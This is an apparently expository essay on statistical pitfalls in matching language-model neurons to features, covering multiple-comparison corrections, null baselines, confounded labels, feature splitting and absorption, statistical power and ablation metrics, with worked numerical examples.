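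The result also depends on how the random groups are made. Randomly rotating the stream before cutting it into groups tests whether the proposed subspaces fit the neurons better than arbitrary subspaces do. Shuffling coordinates between blocks keeps the axes and tests only whether the right coordinates are grouped together. Fixed blocks could pass the rotation test only because single coordinates fit the neurons slightly better than arbitrary directions do, so they need to pass the shuffling test as well.

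A strict one-to-one assignment also can't describe a whole layer. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons per layer, or 224 for each of the 64 groups. If each group gets one neuron, 14,272 neurons are left unmatched, however well they fit a group. One neuron also can't reach every point in a group's 64-dimensional subspace, which takes at least 64 neurons with different write vectors. A more sensible test matches each neuron to its best group, allows any number of neurons per group, and compares the resulting shares with those for random groupings.

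### The 28 arithmetic neurons

The clearest example so far of neurons that match a group comes from *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), which studies how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions like "what month is six months after August?". The model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same mechanism as for ordinary sums, and later converts 14 to February.

To find where the model holds the sum, the researchers trained a small set of directions in the residual stream so that swapping their contents between two prompts would also swap the answers. For addition, 16 of the 4,096 dimensions were enough. Swapping their contents just after the MLP in layer 18 produced the expected answer 96.6% of the time.

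They then measured how much of each layer-18 neuron's write vector lies in this subspace. Their score is the square root of the share s, and 28 neurons scored above 0.4, which corresponds to a share of 0.16. They chose this threshold by eye, but it is far above chance, since a random direction would have an average share of 16/4,096, or 0.0039. The high shares aren't surprising, because training had selected a subspace that holds the sum right after this layer, and any neurons that compute the sum ought to write to it.

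Removing neurons gives better evidence. The table shows the model's accuracy, in percent, with layer 18 intact, with all its neurons except the 28 set to zero, and with only the 28 set to zero. The three calendar and clock tasks use offsets of up to one full cycle.

| Task | Layer intact | Only the 28 neurons | Without the 28 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6 | 86.4 | 24.1 |
| Hours | 93.1 | 80.6 | 50.7 |
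| Months | 81.3 | 77.8 | 36.8 |
| Weekdays | 91.8 | 89.8 | 40.8 |

The 28 neurons make up 0.2% of the layer but account for most of its contribution to these tasks. The list is probably incomplete, because keeping only these neurons causes new addition errors, mostly on large numbers.

Within the subspace, the neurons form clusters, each of which represents the sum on a different circle. The circles have periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and a sum n is at the angle 360° × n/T on the circle with period T. For "four hours after 18:00", the sum is 22, which is at 144 degrees on the circle with period 5 and at 72 degrees on the one with period 10. Each neuron in a cluster writes in a fixed direction in the circle's plane, by an amount that depends on the inputs. Together these contributions point to roughly the right angle, which no single neuron represents alone. A one-to-one assignment would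 match the subspace to one of the 28 neurons and discard the rest.

These circles are different from the circles of weekdays and months described earlier. The model represents the starting day or month on a weekday or month circle, but it doesn't get the answer by moving around that circle. At the end of the prompt, where the model computes the answer, Feucht and colleagues couldn't reliably find a weekday or month circle until layers 22 to 25, well after the addition in layer 18.

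The share also leaves out the sign of a neuron's activation. The two neurons with period 2 write in almost the same direction within the subspace (cosine similarity 0.997), so their shares look alike. But one always has negative activations, so they push in opposite directions, one for odd sums and the other for even sums. Setting just these two to zero made the model more likely to give a neighbouring answer, such as one month too early or too late.

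The transcoder features for addition mentioned earlier are mostly copies of these 28 neurons. When Shabalin and Piotrowski removed the copies' contributions, addition accuracy fell from 94.3% to 30.6%, nearly as much as it falls without the neurons themselves.

A neuron's read vectors may belong to different groups from its write vector. On the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons read one of the two numbers mainly through their gate vector and the other mainly through their up vector. For example, the gate of one neuron with period 5 opens when the starting hour is a multiple of five, while its up side is active when the number of hours to add is 1, 6, 11 and so on. The neuron multiplies the two and writes the result to the subspace for the sum. Separate shares for the gate, up and write vectors would show these differences, but a single share for their average would not.

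## How a search finds matches that are not there

A search that keeps the best of many candidates always returns one, even when none of them really matches. An assignment algorithm will pair up pure noise, and a search for the neuron that best fits a label will return a neuron even if none fits well. To judge the result, one has to know how high the best score would be by chance.

### The best of 458,752 neurons

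Suppose someone flips a coin for each of 1,000 independent passages, then looks for the neuron in Llama 3.1 8B whose average activation correlates best with the result. No neuron has anything to do with the coin. For a single neuron, the correlation will be close to zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√1,000, or 0.03. But the largest of N such correlations on n passages is roughly

√(2 ln N / n)

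For 458,752 neurons, the formula gives 0.16 with 1,000 passages and 0.51 with 100. These are slight overestimates, and the typical values are about 0.15 and 0.46.

Chance can produce higher correlations when firing is rare. Suppose a property is present in five of the 1,000 passages and every neuron fires in five passages at random. About 90 of the 458,752 neurons will fire in two of the passages with the property, giving each a correlation of 0.40. There is about one chance in four that some neuron fires in three of them, for a correlation of 0.60.

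A p-value is the chance that an unrelated neuron would score at least as well as the one observed. A threshold of p = 0.001 lets through about 0.1% of unrelated neurons, so a search over 458,752 of them would return about 459 false matches.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from an earlier case of this mistake. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to predict the emotional situations, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. The 2025 paper describes a similar test on BERT, an early language model from Google, with all its weights replaced by random ones. On 300 sentences from film reviews, several directions in the network's activations correlated with whether the review was positive (p < 0.05).

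### Correcting for the number of tests

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false match among 458,752 neurons below 5%, each match needs a p-value below 0.05/458,752, or about 0.0000001. That requires a correlation of about 0.17 with 1,000 passages, or about 0.50 with 100 passages. According to *The Dead Salmons*, the correlations in the random BERT would probably not remain significant after such a correction.

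Bonferroni's method suits a claim about one neuron. For a list of neurons, the Benjamini–Hochberg method misses fewer real matches. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last position k where the p-value is at most 0.05 × k/458,752, and keeps the first k neurons. On average, no more than 5% of the list will be false matches, provided the tests are independent or positively related in certain ways. At position 1,000, the threshold is about 0.0001, a thousand times Bonferroni's.

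The number of tests includes everything the researcher tried. Searching for 1,500 phrases among the 20,480 signed neurons of one layer takes about 31 million comparisons, and trying several layers or thresholds adds more. Small choices in scoring count too. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested whether a neuron's activation predicts when a matching transcoder feature fires. Because a feature can match either sign of a neuron, they reported the higher of the AUC and 1 minus the AUC. With 20 tokens where the feature fires and 20 where it doesn't, an unrelated pair would average about 0.57 under this rule instead of 0.50. That increase hardly matters for their median of 0.977, but it would matter for a result of 0.6.

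### Choosing and scoring on the same text

Suppose one neuron has a true correlation of 0.3 with a property and the other 458,751 have none. On 100 passages, the real match will usually score between 0.1 and 0.5, while the highest score among the others will reach about 0.46 by chance. The search will almost always pick one of these wrong neurons, and its score will be higher than the real match's true correlation of 0.3. On 1,000 passages, the real match scores about 0.3 and the highest of the others about 0.15, so the search finds the right neuron.

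The usual remedy is to choose the neuron using one part of the text and score it on another, as sparse probing does. If the neuron matched only by chance, its correlation then falls to around zero. Only one neuron is being tested at that point, so an ordinary threshold is strict enough. The text has to be split before the neuron is chosen. Otherwise, even if a classifier is later trained and tested on separate portions, the test portion has already influenced the choice of neuron.

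Noise can also inflate a measurement when no one has selected the best result from many. For example, errors add to the squared length of an estimated vector whichever way they point. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, avoid this when they divide the representation of a word like "walk" into a part for the word, a part for its grammatical class, and a remainder. They estimate each part separately on two halves of the data and take the dot product of the two estimates. If the true vector is zero and the halves give (0.3, −0.4) and (−0.4, −0.2), the squared length from the first half alone is 0.25, but the dot product is −0.04. To test whether two parts overlap more than expected by chance, they also project onto 200 random subspaces of the same size. This estimates the chance level by sampling, whereas the Beta distribution gives it by formula for groups of dimensions.

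### Neighbouring tokens are not separate evidence

Researchers often record activations on millions of tokens, which would make lucky correlations tiny if each token were an independent sample. But if one token of a passage is French, nearly all of them are, and a neuron that is active on one token is often active on the next. For a label that stays the same throughout each passage, the number of independent samples is closer to

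n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of tokens, m is the number per passage, and ρ is the correlation between a neuron's activations on two tokens from the same passage. With 1,000 passages of 100 tokens each and ρ = 0.3, the 100,000 tokens are worth about 3,300 independent ones.

Even a strict correction can fail when tokens are not independent. If researchers treat 100,000 tokens as independent, the Bonferroni threshold for 458,752 neurons is a correlation of 0.017. But the real standard deviation of a chance correlation is also about 0.017, so around a third of all unrelated neurons would pass. Researchers can avoid this by averaging each neuron's activations over a passage and counting passages instead of tokens. When they shuffle labels to measure how often matches arise by chance, they should also move the labels of whole passages, because shuffling token by token would break up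 the runs that cause the problem.

### One neuron, two overlapping properties

A match can also be misleading when the correlation is real. Suppose 100 of 1,000 passages are in French, and accented letters appear in 95 of these and in ten of the other 900. A neuron that fires on exactly the passages with accented letters would identify French passages with 90% precision and 95% recall, and its correlation with French would be 0.92. Someone who tests only for French will report that the neuron responds to French.

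Only 15 of the 1,000 passages distinguish the two explanations: the five French ones without accents and the ten accented ones in other languages. More text of the same kind won't help, and neither will correcting for multiple tests. A better test would use many passages like those 15, for example French text with the accents removed, or Portuguese and Vietnamese text.

The test on 1,500 phrases seems to have this problem. With 3,200 examples per phrase, the best of 20,480 unrelated signed neurons would have an AUC of about 0.54 by chance, so chance can't explain the chosen neurons' much higher scores. But those neurons almost never responded most strongly to their phrase. Shabalin and Piotrowski warn that sparse probing may find neurons that are merely correlated with the property and stand for something else when they are most active. They conclude that sparse probing isn't the right way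 to identify the concepts a unit represents.

### What each null baseline rules out

The formulas above assume independent samples and well-behaved activations. A null baseline avoids these assumptions by repeating the search under conditions that rule out a particular explanation for the match, which differs from one baseline to another.

| Baseline | What stays the same | What a better real score rules out | What it leaves open |
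|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The model, its activations and the number of candidates | The winner was just lucky | The neuron tracks an overlapping property |
| Random directions or rotated neurons | The trained model and the information in the layer | Any set of axes would do as well | The neuron also responds to other things |
| Untrained model | The architecture and the text | The text and the architecture are enough to produce the match | The model may not use the neuron |

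With any of these baselines, one repeats the whole search B times and records the best score each time. *The Dead Salmons* gives the standard formula for the p-value:

p = (1 + number of baseline scores at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

Because each repetition also keeps its best candidate, the comparison accounts for the number of neurons. With B repetitions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 repetitions are enough to get below 0.05. With Bonferroni's correction for a search over 1,500 properties, each property would need about 30,000 repetitions.

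A probe that beats one baseline may not beat another. In a second experiment, *The Dead Salmons* trained probes for sentiment on every layer of the normal BERT and of 100 copies with random weights. These probes used whole layers, not single neurons. Every layer of the trained model did far better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. The other layers may still contain the information, because much of it is already present in the vectors for individual words and survives a pass through random layers.

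The result also depends on which weights are randomised. In Pythia-160M, a probe could explain about 45% of the variation in the latitude and longitude of places from the embeddings of their names alone. When *The Dead Salmons* kept these trained embeddings and randomised the layers above them, the figure was still about 38% at the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better, and by the last layer the difference was far too large to be luck. Someone who compared the probe only with guessing would have credited the layers with information that was mostly in the embeddings.

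Descriptions of learned features pose the same problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with trained weights and with random ones. A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, and a judge used each description to predict which tokens in a text activated the feature. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector.

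The features themselves differed, though. In the random models, a feature's strongest activations tended to be on one or a few tokens in both early and late layers, whereas in the trained models they covered an increasing variety of tokens in later layers. The scores also separated trained from random models better when the models were small, which agrees with Bricken and colleagues' result in a one-layer model. A neuron that responds to one particular word is therefore weak evidence of learning, because an untrained network with thousands of neurons will have some such neurons too. Comparison with an untrained network is more informative for properties that depend on context, such as responding to "return" in Go code but not in other languages.

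### Universal neurons and a rotated baseline

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, used a rotated baseline to look for neurons that appear again when a model is retrained. They had five versions of GPT2-medium that differed only in their random starting weights. For each of the 98,304 neurons in the first version, they did the following:

1. Correlate its activations with those of every neuron in another version, over 100 million tokens, and keep the highest correlation.
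2. Do this for all four other versions and take the average.
3. Repeat the search after replacing the neurons in each layer of the other versions with random mixtures of them, which amounts to an approximate rotation.
4. Subtract the second average from the first.

If a neuron's correlations with its best matches average 0.80, and those with its best matches among the mixtures average 0.25, its excess correlation is 0.55. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, though they say there is no principled threshold. By this threshold, 1,253 neurons in GPT2-medium were universal, or about 1.3%, compared with 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT2-small.

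The subtraction removes correlations that arise only because neurons respond to broad patterns in text, such as whether it is computer code. If half of the layer is more active in code, most mixtures of its neurons will be too. The remaining correlation shows that the other model has a matching neuron, not just the same information spread over its layer.

A rotated baseline measures luck less well. A mixture of thousands of neurons has roughly bell-shaped activations, whereas a real neuron may be silent most of the time and then fire strongly. Two such neurons can coincide on a few tokens by chance, as in the example with five passages, but mixtures rarely do. With 100 million tokens, these coincidences are unlikely to matter much. The matches were also consistent across versions. For the universal neurons, the best correlations in the most and least similar versions differed by only 0.105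 on average, and a lucky match in one version would not be expected to recur in the other three.

Gurnee and colleagues then tested the neurons against several hundred automatic labels, such as whether a token contains a digit, because universality alone doesn't show that a neuron matches a feature. They measured the fraction of the variance in a neuron's activation that the label explains, which for a yes-or-no label equals the square of the correlation. Many of the neurons were easy to interpret. Some responded to one word or to the previous token, others to negation, medical text or places in Canada, and 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet had their own universal neurons. But several neurons often responded to the same word, so even these clear cases can fail the test of uniqueness.

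A feature can also align with the neurons better than a random direction does without matching any single neuron. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*, Neel Nanda's replication of the early dictionary work, measured how unevenly each feature's weights were spread over the neurons and compared them with random weights. Nearly all the features had more uneven weights than the random baseline, so they were related to the neuron axes, but most were still spread over many neurons.

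### The same unit on different texts

A search can only find what the text contains. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) looked at the sentences that most strongly activated units in BERT's last layer. For unit 221, the top sentences among questions from the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia passages described events and began with a date, and those from a collection of novels were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Each text alone would have suggested a clear but different description of the unit.

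Bolukbasi and colleagues showed each set of ten sentences to two people without saying whether a unit had selected them. Both people found a pattern in 80% of the sets for single units, 82% of the sets for random directions, and 14% of the sets of random sentences. Across four collections of text, a unit had 2.5 different patterns on average.

"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" suggests that the patterns appear because BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences at the far end of any direction are likely to be near one another and have something in common. The patterns change from one collection of sentences to another because each collection occupies its own region of the space, so a different cluster lies at the far end. A simple classifier could identify a sentence's collection from its vector with high accuracy.

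Some associations did hold across texts. Bolukbasi and colleagues took words common in all four collections and checked whether each became steadily more or less frequent as a unit's activation rose. In any one collection, 23% to 30% of word-unit pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed one in all four collections, but chance would produce almost none.

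Shone and Dunlap cite this study when they list descriptions that change with the dataset among the reasons researchers moved away from neurons. But the study's "neurons" are coordinates of the hidden state that BERT's last layer produces, not hidden units of an MLP. The architecture gives such coordinates little special status, so it isn't surprising that they did no better than random directions. The study is a good reason to test descriptions on several kinds of text, but much weaker evidence that MLP neurons in particular lack stable meanings.

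The same concern motivated testingthewaters's November 2026 reply to Tigges and colleagues about their neuron descriptions. The reply proposes testing the descriptions on harder kinds of text: patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself, gibberish, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts, and attempts to get around a model's safety training. It also suggests checking whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than simply reading the prompt does. The reply offers no experiments, so it identifies a gap in the evidence but doesn't show that the descriptions fail. Scoring the descriptions separately on each kind of text would settle the matter better than one average score, because good results on common text can hide failures on rare text.

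### Neurons that receive sorted tokens

A mixture-of-experts model does some of the text selection itself, through a router that selects which experts process each token. The router usually does this by multiplying the token's vector by a matrix, so similar tokens tend to go to the same experts. Suppose a neuron would respond to both closing brackets and Japanese text, but the router sends its expert only computer code. Its strongest activations will all be on brackets, so it will look as if it responds only to them.

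This could affect comparisons between kinds of model. Herbst, Wermter and Lee used sparse probing in *The Expert Strikes Back* and found that neurons in experts were consistently less polysemantic than those in ordinary MLPs. The gap widened as the router used a smaller share of the experts. The neurons may be more specialised, or the router may have removed the inputs that would have shown them to be polysemantic.

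inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a post that also counts how many neurons models need per token, tried to separate the two explanations. Expert neurons looked unusually selective, meaning that their strongest activations were on few different tokens, but only on the tokens that the router sent them. The check replaced the router with k-means, a standard algorithm that puts similar vectors into the same group. In two mixture-of-experts models, grouping the same tokens this way made the neurons look almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore comes from sorting the tokens, and doesn't depend on the router's particular choices.

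Sorting may also help explain why expert neurons in Gemma 4 26B-A4B did so much better on two-word phrases than the neurons that process every token. Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute the difference to the larger number of expert neurons, but that also gives the search about 43 times as many candidates. A fairer comparison would search equal numbers of both kinds of neurons and sort the tokens for both.

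Selectivity that comes from the router is still real in one sense, because the neuron never processes the other tokens when the model runs normally. A description that holds only for routed tokens can predict the neuron's behaviour well, as long as it includes the router's role. But it is misleading as evidence that single neurons are selective by themselves, or that neurons in other kinds of model should be equally selective.

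inneratom-ai has not yet run the check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model that Tigges and colleagues studied. The choice of expert in that model depends much less on what the token is, so sorting may explain less of their result.

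## How a search misses matches that are there

A search can also miss a neuron that matches a feature. This error is harder to notice than a false match, because it leaves other researchers no neuron to check.

### Measuring the neuron together with something else

A search can miss a matching neuron if it tests the coordinates of an MLP layer's output instead of the layer's neurons. Each output coordinate is a weighted sum of all the neurons' activations. Suppose one of the 14,336 neurons in a layer of Llama 3.1 8B matches a feature perfectly. If all the neurons were independent and contributed equally to a coordinate, the correlation between that coordinate and the feature would be only about 0.008, or 1/√14,336. Arora and colleagues found circuits about 100 times larger when they used output coordinates instead of neurons.

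Treating a gated neuron's positive and negative activations as one unit does less damage, but it can still hide a match. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on feature A, −5 on feature B and 0 everywhere else, and each feature is present on 1% of tokens. The positive half matches A perfectly, but the correlation between the whole neuron and A is only 0.71. If B is ten times as common as A, the correlation falls to 0.34. In a passage with equal numbers of A and B tokens, the neuron's average activation is zero.

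A gated neuron's activation is positive when its gate and up sides are both positive or both negative, so separating positive from negative activations isn't always enough. Gerstner and Schütze's tool GLUScope shows the 16 texts with the strongest activations for each of the four sign combinations, and how often each combination occurred in about 20 million tokens. The table gives the full results for the "again" neuron.

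| Gate | Up | Activation | Where the strongest activations occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | Positive, up to 3.48 | No clear pattern |
| + | − | Negative, down to −5.12 | Before adverbs such as "meanwhile" and "later" |
| − | + | Weakly negative | No clear pattern |
| − | − | Positive, up to 1.58 | Where "again" is a likely next word, as after "once" |

A list of the strongest positive activations would show only texts from the first row, such as one where "door" comes before "often". Activations in the last row are weaker because SiLU never goes below about −0.28, so when the gate side is negative, the activation can't be larger than 0.28 times the size of the up side.

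Averaging a neuron's activations over a passage can also hide a strong response to a single token. Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 on the one token in a 200-token passage where a feature appears, and varies randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 1 on all other tokens. The feature raises the passage's average by only 0.05, which is less than the average's standard deviation across passages, about 0.07. A classifier that uses the average to detect passages with the feature would have an AUC of about 0.69, while one that uses the highest activation in each passage would be almost perfect.

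A search that uses a single threshold can miss a match at medium activations. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that different concepts tend to produce activations of different sizes in the same neuron, with little overlap. If a neuron's activation is about 2 on colour words and about 6 on chemical names, any threshold low enough to include the colour words also includes the chemical names. The range from 1 to 3 would isolate the colour words, although the neuron as a whole would still be polysemantic.

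### Neurons with a consistent output

Most studies describe a neuron by the text that activates it, an approach Gerstner and Schütze call input-centred analysis. Output-centred analysis describes a neuron by what it does, such as which tokens its write vector makes more likely.

A neuron's inputs and output can give very different impressions. The "again" neuron's output always concerns that word, but only one of the four sign combinations has inputs with an obvious connection to it. The negative activations before "meanwhile" and "later" may mean that the neuron makes "again" less likely when another adverb fits better. The "John" neuron also looks more consistent from its output, because it promotes the same name in two unrelated contexts.

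Researchers can look for such neurons by labelling each token according to what comes next. Labelling the tokens that come just before "again" has a better chance of finding this neuron than labelling "again" itself, which would miss it.

### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

A neuron can match a concept perfectly and still score badly if that concept isn't on the researcher's list. If "pet" is missing from the list, the best label for the pet neuron from Oikarinen and colleagues is "dog", with an intersection over union of 0.67, followed by "animal" with 0.5 and "cat" with 0.33.

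The loss can be much larger when a label covers many more cases than the neuron. Suppose a neuron fires only on "Tuesday", but the label is "day of the week". If the seven days are equally common, and all are rare in the text, the correlation is about 1/√7, or 0.38. It is also 0.38 for a neuron that fires on all seven days when the label is "Tuesday".

A researcher can use precision and recall to distinguish the two cases. The Tuesday neuron has 100% precision for "day of the week" but 14% recall, which suggests that the label is too broad. The neuron for all seven days has 100% recall for "Tuesday" but 14% precision. A polysemantic neuron could have the same scores, so the researcher has to check what else the neuron fires on. If it fires only on other days of the week, a broader label will fit.

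### Split and absorbed dictionary features

Dictionary features can also be too narrow. In feature splitting, a dictionary divides one feature among several units. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into units for commas, periods and question marks, leaving no unit for punctuation in general.

Suppose punctuation makes up 10% of tokens: 5% commas, 4% periods and 1% question marks. A neuron that fires equally on all punctuation has correlations of 0.69, 0.61 and 0.30 with the separate units for these marks. In the simple model of splitting in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026), the units that a feature splits into all keep its write vector, so comparing weights may still reveal the match. Their activations also add up to the original feature's activation, so comparing the neuron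 with their sum would restore the match.

Splitting doesn't show that the language model itself makes these finer distinctions. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on artificial data with only two underlying features. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed units scored better on the training objective than the best possible dictionary of two units.

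In feature absorption, a unit for a general feature stops firing wherever a more specific unit can do its work. The sparsity penalty is enough to cause this. Suppose a model represents "begins with S" by a direction g and the word "short" by a perpendicular direction s, both of length 1. The activation vector is then g + s on "short" and g on other words that begin with S. Two dictionaries can reconstruct both vectors perfectly:

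| | General unit reads | General unit writes | Specific unit reads | Specific unit writes | Total activity on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | g | g | s | s | 2 |
| Absorbed | g − s | g | s | g + s | 1 |

In the second dictionary, the general unit doesn't fire on "short", because (g − s) · (g + s) = 0. Training favours this dictionary because it has the same error and less activity. The example doesn't prove that training always reaches such a solution.

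A neuron that reads g fires on every word beginning with S. Its read vector has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the general unit's, just above the usual threshold of 0.7. If the dictionary absorbs three specific words in this way, the general unit reads g − s₁ − s₂ − s₃, the similarity drops to 0.5, and the neuron fails the test.

*A is for Absorption* (2024) studied this problem in autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B. It found a unit that detected words beginning with S fairly well (F1 of 0.81) but didn't fire on "short". Another unit, specific to "short", fired instead. Removing this second unit lowered the model's score for the correct first letter by more than 6 relative to the average wrong letter, while no other unit had an effect larger than 0.5.

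To measure how common absorption and splitting are, researchers use sparse probing to select the units that best detect a given first letter. They then count absorption by looking for words where the selected units fail, as *Tree SAE* (2026) explains. They count a feature as split if adding another unit to the probe raises F1 by more than 0.03. Average absorption rates in the Gemma study reached about 35% and were higher in larger and sparser dictionaries. These rates apply to one spelling task and depend on thresholds the researchers set by hand.

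It isn't clear how much splitting and absorption affect comparisons between neurons and transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski say that neither appears in their transcoders by default, though they found two published transcoder features that both followed one neuron's response to line position. The starting point of training may matter more. In their mixture-of-experts layer, starting training from the neurons' own read vectors raised the share of neurons with a matching feature from 25.6% to 44.0%.

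### Too few examples

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a match that exists. It can be low for rare features even in a large text. A feature that occurs once per 100,000 tokens appears about 10 times in a million tokens. If a neuron catches 6 of these 10 cases, the 95% confidence interval for its recall is 26% to 88%. If it catches 60 of 100, the interval is 50% to 70%, but finding 100 cases would take about 10 million tokens.

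A strict cut-off makes the problem worse. If a researcher accepts only neurons that catch at least eight of the ten cases, a neuron with a true recall of 80% will fail about a third of the time.

Correcting for the number of neurons searched also makes real matches easier to miss. With 100 passages, the Bonferroni threshold for 458,752 neurons is a correlation of about 0.50, which a neuron with a true correlation of 0.4 would reach only about 11% of the time. With 1,000 passages, the same neuron would pass almost every time. Using more passages therefore protects against both false matches and missed ones.

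### Noisy labels

Errors in the labels lower a neuron's correlation even when the neuron itself makes no mistakes. If the errors don't depend on the neuron's activation once the true label is fixed, then

observed correlation = true correlation × correlation between true and noisy labels

Suppose a feature is present on 1% of tokens, and a language model labels 95% of tokens correctly, both where the feature is present and where it is absent. In a million tokens, it correctly labels 9,500 of the 10,000 that have the feature, but it also wrongly labels 49,500 others as having it. These labels have a correlation of only 0.38 with the true ones, so even a neuron that matched the feature perfectly would score 0.38. A neuron with a true correlation of 0.5 would score 0.19.

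On a balanced sample, where half of the tokens have the feature, the same labeller would lower a perfect neuron's correlation only to 0.90. To correct for this loss, a researcher can check a random sample of labels by hand and divide the observed correlation by the correlation between the hand-checked and original labels. This correction fails if the neuron and the labeller tend to make the same mistakes, for example if both respond to an obvious keyword.

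### A test that could not succeed

Sometimes a test has no power at all. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained probes for six moral concepts on OLMo-2 1B and compared their directions. A theory from psychology puts care, fairness and liberty in one group and loyalty, authority and sanctity in another. If the model followed this division, directions should be more similar within a group than between groups.

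To get a p-value, Reblitz-Richardson compared the predicted division with every way of assigning the six concepts to two groups of three. There are 20 assignments, but swapping the names of the two groups changes nothing, so only 10 are distinct. Even if the predicted division had scored best, its p-value would have been 1/10, or 0.10, so the test could not have reached the usual threshold of 0.05, as Reblitz-Richardson points out. The finding of "no evidence" for the theory's division is therefore weak evidence about whether the model follows it. With eight concepts in two groups of four, there would be 35 distinct divisions, and the smallest possible p-value would be about 0.03.

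The same limit applies to one-to-one pairings of neurons with features. There are six ways to pair three neurons with three features, so if a researcher tests a predicted pairing against all the others, the smallest possible p-value is 1/6, or 0.17. With four neurons and four features, it is 1/24, or 0.04. Researchers can calculate this minimum before they run the test.

### Positive controls

A positive control is a case where the researcher already knows that a match exists. Running the search on many such cases shows how often it finds the match.

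With artificial data, researchers can choose all the features themselves. In one experiment that Shi and colleagues review, the data contained 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each dictionary had 3,200 units. A direction counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with some unit was at least 0.8. Two kinds of dictionary explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the directions, while another kind recovered 99.9%. Failing to find a feature with either of the first two kinds would therefore have been almost no evidence that the feature didn't exist.

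Models trained on board games provide a more realistic control, because the rules define the state of the board exactly. On a chess model, the best dictionaries scored 0.48 on a measure of how well single units classify known board properties, compared with 0.98 for linear probes that could use the whole layer. The probes show that the model represents most of these properties, so the dictionaries' low score can't be explained by the properties being absent. But the properties may be spread over several units, so this control is a better test of the search for a feature than of the search for a single matching neuron.

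Shabalin and Piotrowski ran a control in which the right answers were neurons. They trained other gated MLPs, called students, to imitate an MLP layer with 10,240 neurons from Gemma 3 4B. They then counted how many of the original neurons had a counterpart in each student, using a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 for both read and write vectors. If each student neuron can match only one original neuron, the number of matches can't exceed the number of neurons in the student.

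| Neurons in the student | Original neurons matched | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|
| 10,240 | 72.6% | 100% |
| 5,120 | 28.2% | 50% |
| 2,560 | 6.3% | 25% |
| 1,280 | 0.9% | 12.5% |

The largest student could have copied the layer exactly but still missed more than a quarter of its neurons. The smallest reproduced about 85% of the variance in the layer's output but matched fewer than 1% of its neurons. Neurons with strong average activity were more likely to have a match, especially in the smaller students. A learned replacement can therefore imitate a layer fairly well without revealing the neurons that produce its output.

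For a search that uses labels, the control can be simpler. A researcher can add an artificial neuron to the recorded activations and make it fire on, say, 90% of the tokens where a hand-checked feature is present and on a few where it is absent. The researcher then runs the search with the same noisy labels, amount of text and thresholds used for real neurons, and checks whether it finds the artificial one. Repeating this with rarer and more common features, and with weaker matches, shows which kinds of match the search would miss.

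The recovery rate also helps estimate the true share of features that have matching neurons. If the search finds 120 of 200 planted neurons, its recovery rate is about 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of 53% to 67%. If the same search finds matching neurons for 12% of real features, the true share is about 20%, assuming that none of these matches are false and that real matches are as easy to find as planted ones. Real matches are probably harder to find, because the researcher designed the planted neurons to fit the label, so the true share could be higher.

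## Tests that switch neurons off

A neuron can correlate perfectly with a feature even if removing it wouldn't change the model's predictions. For example, a neuron might fire on exactly the French tokens, but later layers don't use the direction it writes in, or many other neurons write the same information. A neuron with a weak correlation can matter more. If it fires on only 1% of French text, but nothing else in the model detects French in those passages, removing it will cause errors there.

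To find out which neurons a model depends on, researchers switch some of them off and measure what the model loses. This is called ablation.

### Ablation, faithfulness and completeness

Zero ablation sets a neuron's activation to zero, which can do more damage than intended. If a neuron's activation always lies between 4 and 6, later layers have adapted to receiving about 5 times its write vector on every token, and zeroing the neuron removes that constant. Mean ablation sets the activation to its average over a dataset, here 5, so the model loses only the information in the activation's variation. A third method inserts the activation from a different input, as in the experiment with the years 2000 and 2023.

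Researchers often ablate everything except a small set of neurons that they think performs a task. Such a set is called a circuit. Let m(S) be the model's score on the task when the neurons in S work normally and all others are ablated. For a circuit C, the remaining neurons R, and the full set of neurons M,

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(R) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

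where m(∅) is the score with every neuron ablated. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Low completeness is good, despite the name, because it means that the rest of the model can't do the task without the circuit.

Suppose the score is 5 for the intact model, 1 with all neurons ablated, 4.6 with only the circuit working and 1.2 with only the circuit ablated. The faithfulness is then (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9, and the completeness is (1.2 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.05.

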